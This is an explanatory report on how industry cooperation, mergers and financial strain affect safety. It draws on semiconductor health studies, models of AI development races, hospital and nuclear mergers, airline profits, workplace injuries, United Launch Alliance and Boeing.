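Chip makers' most important joint safety study followed a 1988 study at a single factory, which found more miscarriages among women who worked in fabrication rooms, where wafers are processed. The 1988 study covered only 34 pregnancies in those rooms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then paid $3.8 million for the joint study. A team at the University of California, Davis designed and ran it independently, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*.

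Fourteen companies took part. Schenker, Gold and colleagues (1995), in *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work*, describe two ways in which the team measured miscarriages:

- They interviewed 904 women who had become pregnant between 1986 and 1989 while working at the companies, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records.
- They followed another 403 women and tested their urine daily, which revealed pregnancies that ended before the woman knew about them.

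In the interviews, women from fabrication rooms had a 43% higher risk of miscarriage than other employees, after adjustment for factors such as age and smoking. The margin of error was wide, from a 5% lower risk to a 109% higher one. *Prospective Monitoring of Early Fetal Loss and Clinical Spontaneous Abortion* (Eskenazi, Gold and colleagues, 1995) reported that, in the urine tests, 63% of pregnancies were lost among fabrication workers and 46% among others. However, the fabrication workers had only 19 pregnancies and the others 34.

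The results for particular chemicals were more convincing. Fabrication workers use a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, which then contained ethylene glycol ether solvents. Women with any exposure to the photoresist chemicals had a 35% higher risk of miscarriage, and those with higher exposure had more than twice the usual risk. Schenker and colleagues concluded that glycol ethers probably caused miscarriages, because risk rose with exposure and earlier toxicology also implicated them. A Johns Hopkins study at IBM found a similar pattern.

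The evidence is mixed. Kim, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion*, combined studies of women who worked between 1980 and 1993. Fabrication work raised the risk of miscarriage by a statistically significant 29%. The combined increase for glycol ethers was 43%, but it was not significant and the studies' results were inconsistent. These chemicals are still the most likely cause, because the risk rose with exposure.

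The companies could not have found the problem by checking whether they met the legal limits, because the available air measurements were well below them. For the same reason, regulators were not forcing companies to act. The trade association funded a large study and found a hazard that individual companies would have struggled to detect, because few had enough pregnant employees. The study cost about 2% of what SEMATECH spent in a single year.

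Researchers had raised concerns about the solvents by 1983, but women in the study were still working with them in 1989. Large American chip makers seem to have replaced the solvents by the mid-1990s, about 12 years after the early warnings and several years after the 1988 study.

Scientific evidence and the risk of lawsuits probably both influenced the companies. Lawyers later used the findings against the industry, for example in Alexander Law's *Electronics industry fraud, cancer and birth defects*. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to remove a hazard, but can also discourage it from paying for research that might reveal one. Funding a study through a trade association reduces this problem because the results don't single out one employer.

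### Later evidence from South Korea

By then, chip production had spread across Asia, and the American study did not settle whether factories there were safe. Kim, Kim and Lim (2015), in *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, used national insurance records to study an average of 38,822 women a year at South Korea's three largest microelectronics companies. The table shows how many women were treated for a miscarriage between 2008 and 2012.

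| Group | Ages 20–29, per 1,000 women a year | Ages 30–39, per 1,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics workers | 2.23 | 3.64 |
| All insured employees | 1.60 | 2.18 |
| Bank workers | 1.97 | 2.66 |

Women in their twenties had rates 40% higher than employees in general, and women in their thirties had rates 67% higher. The comparison with bank workers is weaker because the study's case counts suggest that the difference for women in their twenties could be due to chance, although the study's text reverses the two age groups.

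These records were not enough to identify a cause. They did not show how many women were pregnant or who worked in fabrication, and by then the industry had phased out ethylene glycol ethers. Other chemicals, night shifts or long hours might have been responsible.

A later Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry* (2017), looked at women's actual jobs. It found that 12.6% of pregnancies among fabrication workers ended in miscarriage, compared with 11.1% among clerical workers, a difference that could be due to chance. Before 2008, the odds of miscarriage were about twice as high for women who packaged finished chips as for clerical workers. The risk may therefore have continued in some jobs after the American findings, but there is no good evidence that glycol ethers were still causing it.

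### Pressure from Congress and a shared emissions target

SEMATECH's public funding gave outsiders a way to influence its research. In 1988 the defence agency overseeing the grant refused to pay until SEMATECH promised a detailed plan and at least 20% of its budget for outside work. Community groups in Silicon Valley, where chip plants had contaminated groundwater with solvents, lobbied Congress to require cleaner production in return for the subsidy. In 1992 Congress set aside $10 million of SEMATECH's federal money for environmental research.

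SEMATECH's environment, safety and health programme studied ways to use fewer hazardous chemicals and pollute less. Members could share this work easily because they bought similar machines and chemicals and faced many of the same rules. The programme was a small part of the consortium's budget. The consortium already existed for commercial reasons, so campaigners only had to change how it spent some of its money.

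The industry's agreement on perfluorocarbons (PFCs) went further, because it included a measurable target. Chip makers use these gases to etch circuits and clean equipment. PFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and some remain in the atmosphere for thousands of years. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, which brings together the industry's trade associations, agreed to cut members' PFC emissions by 2010 to at least 10% below their level in a baseline year, which was 1995 for most members.

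Members cut PFC emissions by 32%, more than three times the target. The target covered total emissions, so companies could not meet it merely by polluting less per chip while making more chips. They changed their production processes, switched to other gases and installed equipment that destroyed PFCs before they left the factory.

Governments played a large part in this. The US Environmental Protection Agency had started a voluntary programme with chip makers in 1996, and countries had agreed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, so companies had good reason to expect regulation if they did nothing. An agreement across the main producing regions also gave companies that paid for cleaner equipment less reason to worry that foreign competitors would avoid the expense.

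The size of the cut doesn't show how much the agreement achieved, because some companies might have adopted better cleaning processes anyway to waste less gas. The industry also collected the emissions data itself. Unlike the self-driving consortium's best practices, however, the agreement had a numerical target and a deadline that the council set in advance, which made failure easy to recognise.

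## How a merger or joint venture changes the incentive to spend on safety

The chip makers' emissions agreement gave each company less reason to fear that competitors would save money by polluting. Companies racing to release a new product have a similar fear about safety testing, because the one that tests most carefully may release last. A merger can end that race, but it also removes some of the pressures that keep competing companies careful.

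### Two firms that both skip testing

Suppose two firms are racing to launch the same kind of product. The winner earns 100, but loses it all if the product causes a serious accident. The risk of an accident is 5% with testing and 20% without. If both firms test or both skip testing, each wins half the time. If only one skips testing, it wins 80% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, each firm earns the following on average.

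| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 47.5 | 19 |
| Firm skips | 64 | 40 |

Skipping pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms skip and earn 40 each, although they would earn 47.5 each if both tested.

A merged firm has no rival to race. It earns 95 if it tests and 80 if it doesn't, so it tests. A joint venture has the same incentive if neither parent keeps a competing programme.

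However, the merged firm gains only 15 from testing, so it will skip the tests if they cost more than that. It will also be back in a race if an equally fast rival stays outside the merger, because it then faces the choices in the table. Testing would still be worthwhile if the merged firm had a long lead over that rival. If it could test and still win 85% of the time, it would earn about 81, compared with 80 if it skipped testing and won every time.

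The case for merging depends heavily on how much testing slows a firm down. If skipping tests raised a firm's chance of winning only to 55%, the firm would earn 44 against a rival that tests, less than the 47.5 it would earn by testing too. Both firms would then test even without a merger.

### Races between several teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Capability usually decides the winner when μ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting safety when μ is small.

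Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

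*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
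| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 53% to 42%. Keeping all three teams but halving the enmity between them lowers it more, to 32%. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. A joint venture might also reduce enmity between its parent companies, since each profits when the venture succeeds.

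More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Whether a merger reduces risk also depends on which teams merge, because one that creates a close challenger to the leader could increase it. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and *e* is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If the two weaker teams merge and reach 1.5, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader instead buys the second team and reaches 1.8, its lead over the remaining team is 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues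 recommend encouraging mergers, but their model does not cover how capable a merged team would be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies deciding how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving early but considers only its own share of the risk it adds for everyone. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption, so the differences between these probabilities matter more than their levels. If all three companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the probability would fall to 6%. Going from three companies to two achieves only about a third of that reduction.

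Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing towards AGI, an AI that can do a wide range of mental work as well as people, even though each expects to end up worse off by achieving it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win.

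Extra money for each firm can lower the risk when there are few firms but raises it when there are many. If so, a merger might do more for safety when the partners keep their combined budget than when they merge to spend less.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' table, the risk is lowest when no team has any information. A team that discovers a close rival has more to gain by cutting safety. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in their summary of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information stops a competitor from starting a dangerous race in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

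Information is more useful if firms can react to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low enough and hold back if it is high enough. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

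The testing example works the same way if the firms expect to race repeatedly. Suppose each firm tests until the other skips, after which both skip forever. A firm that skips gains 16.5 once and then loses 7.5 in every later race. Testing is worthwhile if the chance of another race is at least 69% each time. But if one race could settle the market for good, the threat of retaliation does little to deter skipping.

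Gan finds that if AI companies all published their capability research immediately, they would slow down to the pace set by the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. Similarly, in the earlier research-spending model, firms that shared results without joint budgets did less research. That was a drawback in the earlier model, but a slowdown could make everyone safer in a dangerous race.

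The models are less reliable on how a firm behaves when it falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, implies that a weak state that is behind will avoid a risky technology unless it catches up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves also raise the winner's risk of a setback. Players in a game can't hurt anyone, so their choices are weak evidence about companies. Still, a merger that puts one firm far ahead might make the others more reckless.

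### Five conditions for cooperation

Rivals can sometimes cooperate on safety while staying separate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five conditions that make this more likely. The last column applies them to the testing example, where *p* is the chance that the rival tests.

| Condition | Meaning | Testing example |
|---|---|---|
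| High trust | Each firm expects the other to cooperate | *p* is high |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | 47.5 is high |
| Low exposure | A firm that cooperates alone loses little | 19 is not much lower |
| Low advantage | A firm that cheats alone gains little | 64 is not much higher |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | 40 is low |

A firm should test if

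47.5*p* + 19(1 − *p*) > 64*p* + 40(1 − *p*).

Trust alone can't get both firms to test, because even a firm that is certain its rival will test earns more by skipping. A penalty of 18 would lower the payoffs for skipping from 64 to 46 and from 40 to 22. Each firm would then test if it thought the other was at least 67% likely to do so. A penalty of 20 would lower that threshold to about 22%. A small change in the penalty can therefore greatly affect whether an agreement holds.

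The self-driving consortium AVSC had no penalties, and its members could not inspect each other's tests, so it did little to increase trust or reduce the advantage of cheating. Askell and colleagues suggest that nuclear operators' peer review works better than the chemical industry's voluntary programme because a regulator can back the reviews with sanctions. They stress that firms cooperating on safety can still compete on everything else.

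### How combining can weaken safety

Competition sometimes makes products safer. A car maker that spends 10 on better brakes might win customers worth 15 from a rival. If the two merge, many of those customers would buy from the merged company anyway, so the brakes might bring in only 5, less than they cost. Askell and colleagues think that a company that expects no competitors would probably still have some market incentive for safety, but a weaker one.

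This argument applies only where buyers can judge safety. They can compare crash-test ratings, but they can't inspect aviation software or a complex AI model. A merger is therefore most likely to weaken visible safety features while reducing the pressure to skip tests that customers can't see.

Separate firms also provide independent checks. Suppose the same hazard affects two firms' products, and each firm's safety team has a 60% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If the firms merge and keep only one team, the hazard is more likely to go unnoticed, even if that team's chance of finding it rises to 70%. But separate firms get the full benefit only if the one that finds the hazard warns the other, and a competitor may prefer to stay quiet.

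A merged company that replaces two designs with one also puts more customers at risk from the same error. If two designs each have an independent 5% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that both have one is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single design used by everyone. The average number of customers affected is the same, but one large failure may be much worse than two small ones, for example if it hits every hospital at once.

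Sharing a design while still competing for customers can be worse than merging or staying fully separate. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it first and release it later. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being dangerous, and testing always reveals the danger. A safe product without a rival earns 100 in each of two periods, and a dangerous one costs its owner 100. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market if its rival releases later.

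If the firms use the same design, each expects a payoff of 22.5 if both wait, 26 if it alone releases now, and 9 if it alone waits. Both therefore release untested products and expect 17.5. With unrelated designs, a firm whose rival waits expects 35 by waiting and 31 by releasing, so both can wait. A shared design makes it more likely that both products will turn out safe and compete later, which raises the value of an early lead.

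A joint venture that develops one system for its parent companies to sell separately could lead those companies to race to release it. They could avoid this by agreeing on a single test that the system must pass before either company sells it.

Choi and colleagues also find that if tests are unreliable, firms may wait longer than would maximize their joint profit. Each hopes that the other will release first and reveal whether the design is safe. A merger would end this waiting game, but the merged firm could also combine both firms' test results, which would give it more reason to wait. A merger could therefore either speed up or delay release.

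Partners in a joint venture may free ride on each other's safety work, as they can on any other engineering. Sharing the cost of a test is easier than sharing responsibility for noticing a problem, because each partner may assume that the other's engineers have checked. A controlling owner can also be inattentive, as GM was when it let Cruise run largely independently, but then it is clear who should have acted.

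Merging companies often promise to cut costs, and having two safety departments looks like an easy place to save. Some of their work may be duplicated, such as running the same standard test twice. But the second department may also independently catch the first one's mistakes. The savings appear in the accounts immediately, while the added risk usually stays hidden. In the testing example, managers who skip the tests still avoid an accident four times out of five, so they may conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

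### Harm to people outside the firms

A merger makes each partner consider how its accidents could harm the other. Before a merger, for example, a robotaxi company may ignore the stricter rules that its crash could bring on a competitor. But the merger gives the owners no new reason to consider harm to pedestrians, who don't own shares in either company.

Suppose an accident in the testing example would also cost outsiders 1,000. Testing cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, so it saves outsiders 150 on average and the merged firm 15. The tests are worth 165 to society but only 15 to the firm. If they cost 60, the firm will skip them even though it has no rival.

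Liability narrows this gap. If a court would make the firm pay 200 after an accident, the firm would spend up to 45 on testing. But a company can't pay more than it owns, as Askell and colleagues point out. A merger that creates a richer company can therefore strengthen the incentive to test. A joint venture with few assets of its own may weaken that incentive if the parent companies aren't liable for its debts.

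Making firms pay for all the harm isn't always best either, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. A firm that bears the full harm but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious. In Choi and colleagues' model, the ideal liability is the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the customers' gain for each unit of profit. If the customers' gain equals the firm's profit, *C* is 1, and a firm that causes 1,000 in harm should pay 500.

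Courts also need to know who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. A merger that leaves only one possible source can make the responsible company easier to identify, but it can't help if nobody knows the product caused the harm. Even Gan's common rule counts only what the AI companies stand to lose, so people outside those companies might reasonably want a slower pace.

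### What to look for after a merger

These arguments can all be partly right, and the effects they describe can cancel out. A merged company might test for longer but miss faults that the lost second team would have found, leaving its accident rate unchanged. Researchers therefore need to measure testing, staffing and accidents separately.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
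| Merging ends a race | Companies test for longer before release, especially if they were close rivals and no other strong competitor remains |
| Merging weaker rivals intensifies a race | The leader cuts its testing when the merged company gets close to it |
| Less rivalry weakens quality | Safety features that buyers can compare get worse, while hidden ones change less |
| Merging removes independent checks | Faults common to the industry take longer to find, especially if the merged company closes one safety team |
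| A shared design spreads errors | Each fault affects more products, even if faults are no more common |
| Partners neglect shared responsibility | Ventures with equal owners miss more warnings than similar ventures with one controlling owner |
| Savings targets reduce safety work | Safety spending falls faster than development spending soon after the merger, and falls most where the targets are largest |
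| Owners undervalue harm to outsiders | Companies protect customers better than bystanders before and after a merger, and stronger liability narrows the difference |

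## Measured effects of consolidation and financial strain on safety

New technologies rarely have enough firms to test these predictions, so the best measurements come from older industries that count their accidents, such as hospitals, nuclear power and airlines. A merger can change both a firm's owner and its finances, and these changes may affect safety differently.

### Hospital mergers

Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied 246 American hospitals bought by other hospitals or hospital groups between 2009 and 2013. They measured the change in quality of care from the years before each purchase to the third year after it, then subtracted the change over the same period at 1,986 hospitals that kept their owners. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups.

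| Measure | Change at acquired hospitals, relative to the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ratings of their experience | −0.17 standard deviations | −0.26 to −0.07 |
| Use of recommended treatments | +0.22 standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | −0.03 percentage points | −0.20 to 0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | −0.10 percentage points | −0.53 to 0.34 |

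The fall in ratings would move a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Almost all of the improvement in treatment happened before the purchases, so it can't be attributed to the new owners. The result for deaths is fairly precise and is compatible with anything from 20 fewer deaths to 14 more per 10,000 patients admitted.

The choice of buyer may matter more than the loss of a competitor. The ratings fell mainly at hospitals whose buyers already had poor ratings, and Harvard Medical School noted that good buyers did not spread their higher standards in the same way. Purchases by a buyer in the same state, which are more likely to reduce competition, had much the same effect as purchases in general. The results still fit the prediction that weaker competition harms visible quality first, because patients can judge how staff treat them more easily than they can judge their risk of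 dying.

Rural hospitals did better. Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 that merged with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths among heart attack patients fell from 9.4% to 5.0% at the merged hospitals and from 7.9% to 6.3% at the others, so the difference in differences was

(5.0 − 9.4) − (6.3 − 7.9) = −2.8 percentage points.

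After adjustment for differences between patients, hospitals and communities, the death rate for heart attacks fell by an estimated 1.8 percentage points more at merged hospitals than at the comparison hospitals in the first year after a merger. By the fifth year, the difference for heart attacks could have been due to chance, but the combined death rate for six conditions had fallen by 0.76 points more at the merged hospitals. Complications after planned surgery fell equally in both groups.

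Many rural hospitals are short of money and specialists, and most are the only acute hospital in their community. A merger can bring them resources without removing a local competitor. Merged hospitals may also have gained from practice, since their average number of heart attack cases rose from 26 in the first year to 35 in the fifth.

Other evidence on hospital deaths is mixed. *Impact of hospital mergers*, a systematic review, covers four studies of heart attack deaths. Only one found a statistically significant effect, an increase in deaths at the acquiring hospital. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* followed 181,252 patients at a Brooklyn hospital and found lower mortality after the university hospital group NYU Langone fully absorbed it.

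A new owner can relieve a hospital's financial strain or add to it. Private equity firms, for example, often borrow heavily to buy a hospital and make the hospital repay the debt. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% increase in falls, infections and other adverse events among Medicare patients at hospitals bought by private equity firms, compared with hospitals these firms did not buy.

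### Competition between English hospitals

In 2006 England's National Health Service (NHS) told family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. It also began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so hospitals could compete for patients on quality but not on price.

Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest, with no detectable increase in spending. People having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital, so the gain probably came from better management in general. A separate survey found better management at English hospitals with more competition.

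An earlier NHS reform had the opposite result. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, found that hospital competition in the 1990s was associated with more deaths after heart attacks. At the time, the public bodies that paid for care chose the hospitals. They could bargain over price but had little information about quality. A hospital that can win contracts by charging less has a reason to cut spending on whatever its buyers can't see. Competition seems to improve safety when firms can't undercut each other and customers can tell which firm is safer.

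### Nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with the half that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

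Hausman thinks the new owners maintained their plants better because a shutdown cost them more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for each day it is shut down. The argument assumes that the regulator will close an unsafe plant. It may not apply to a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

The safety improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found much smaller effects on unplanned emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. The evidence for better safety is now weak, but neither side found that safety got worse.

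The plant sales that consolidated ownership also changed how owners earned money, so even a clear improvement in safety would not show that consolidation caused it. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate the two changes together with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. By then three companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

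None of these measures captures the risk of a catastrophe, which consolidation may affect differently. The environmental group Riverkeeper (2011) warned that large companies were placing their plants in limited-liability subsidiaries, which could let the parent company avoid some of the cost of an accident.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators also cooperate on safety without merging. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belongs to it.

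Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and checking records, and compares the plant with the best in the industry rather than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the problems with the operator's chief executive. It keeps the reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking INPO's judgment.

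Nuclear operators have a financial interest in each other's safety. If a severe accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute. The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so members with poor grades pay more.

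Each year, INPO presents plants' performance to a meeting of the industry's chief executives. This is embarrassing for the head of a badly run plant, who has to face colleagues who know about it and might have to help pay for an accident there.

Despite the embarrassment of repeated criticism from INPO in the 1980s, the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, made little progress until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped it from earning money. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

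Closer scrutiny by the regulator may also improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that a 1% longer review of a reactor's operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month afterwards. The relationship held under many statistical controls, but the NRC did not assign long reviews at random, so the reactors may have differed in other ways.

INPO's effect is harder to measure. Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from several in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and no American operator stayed outside INPO to provide a comparison.

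### Airlines with thin profits

Cost pressure may also affect safety directly, whether or not it leads firms to combine. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the earlier year's margin avoids mistaking a loss caused by an accident for a cause of that accident.

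An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with average safety in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate's margin of error narrowly includes zero. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, so better management at some airlines doesn't fully explain why the more profitable ones were safer.

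The table shows how accidents and less serious incidents changed with each extra percentage point of margin, using those comparisons within airlines.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Medium | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large | −0.7% (could be chance) | +0.7% |

Large airlines may have easier access to credit, or the federal regulator may watch them more closely and so leave them less freedom to cut safety spending. Proving that large and small airlines differ requires the incident data, which are less reliable than the accident data because airlines decide what to report.

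Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found a more complicated pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Brigham Young University reported that the airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. Managers may be most tempted to put off maintenance when they are just short of a financial target, because the savings can be enough to reach it. An airline far below its goal has less to gain from the delay.

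### Debt and workplace injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied many industries besides airlines, matching injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

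Borrowing might not be the cause, since badly run companies could have both more debt and more accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut encouraged companies to bring foreign profits back to the United States.
- In 2008 companies with a lot of debt due that year struggled to replace it during the financial crisis.
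- Changes in the price of oil gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash, compared with similar workplaces whose owners were less affected. A typical increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test involved only 19 exposed companies, and unknown differences could have biased any one of the three tests, but they would have had to bias all three in the same direction to produce this pattern.

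An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it used a small sample and counted violations instead of injuries. A company could cut training, for example, without committing a violation that an inspector would notice.

Loan contracts usually include covenants, such as a limit on total debt, and a company that breaks one gives its lender more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after such breaches and attributes this to lenders' demands for lower costs. Lenders gain this control without any merger or reduction in competition.

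A merger can create similar pressure in a company that has plenty of money. BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco in 1998, and the following year it told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. An explosion at Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. Federal investigators partly blamed cost-cutting, including a decision not to replace a worn valve. Amoco had also cut spending at the refinery before the merger, so BP worsened an existing problem.

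### United Launch Alliance

Boeing and Lockheed Martin each developed a rocket in the 1990s, the Delta IV and the Atlas V, expecting commercial satellite customers to pay much of the cost. The commercial market then collapsed, and launches became more expensive for the US government. In 2005 the companies proposed a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), to make and launch both rockets. They promised to save the government $100 million to $150 million a year.

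The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded in 2006 that the venture would reduce competition, with a risk of higher prices and less innovation. The Defense Department supported the venture anyway, arguing that a combined workforce would make access to space more reliable and that this benefit to national security outweighed the harm to competition. The FTC approved the venture on conditions, including that ULA treat other satellite makers as fairly as it treats its parent companies.

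ULA has since made more than 150 launches without completely losing a payload, although a faulty valve left two spy satellites in the wrong orbit in 2007. If each launch had a 2% chance of failure, the chance of 150 successes in a row would be only about 5%, so the true risk was probably lower. But the joint venture may not be the reason, because the Atlas V had already succeeded in all eight of its launches before ULA took over.

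The venture also kept both rockets in service for years, so a fault in one would not have grounded every military satellite. Most merging companies would have dropped one design to save money, but the Defense Department was by far the largest customer and was willing to pay for two.

Prices later confirmed the FTC's concern. ULA had almost no American competition for large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015. The next year SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40% less than the Air Force had expected to pay. By 2017 ULA had cut the price of an Atlas V launch by about a third. ULA remained reliable after SpaceX began competing, so it had not needed a monopoly to launch safely.

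### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in August 1997. Many former employees blame the merger for a change in culture that they say led to two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In their account, McDonnell Douglas's managers gained control of the larger company and put costs ahead of engineering.

Boeing's history offers some support for the idea that consolidation and financial strain can harm safety. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. He said he had meant to run Boeing more like a business and less like an engineering firm. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its main aircraft engineers in Seattle. On the 737 MAX, software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing played down the software to regulators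 and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Congressional investigators later described strong pressure to cut costs and meet deadlines.

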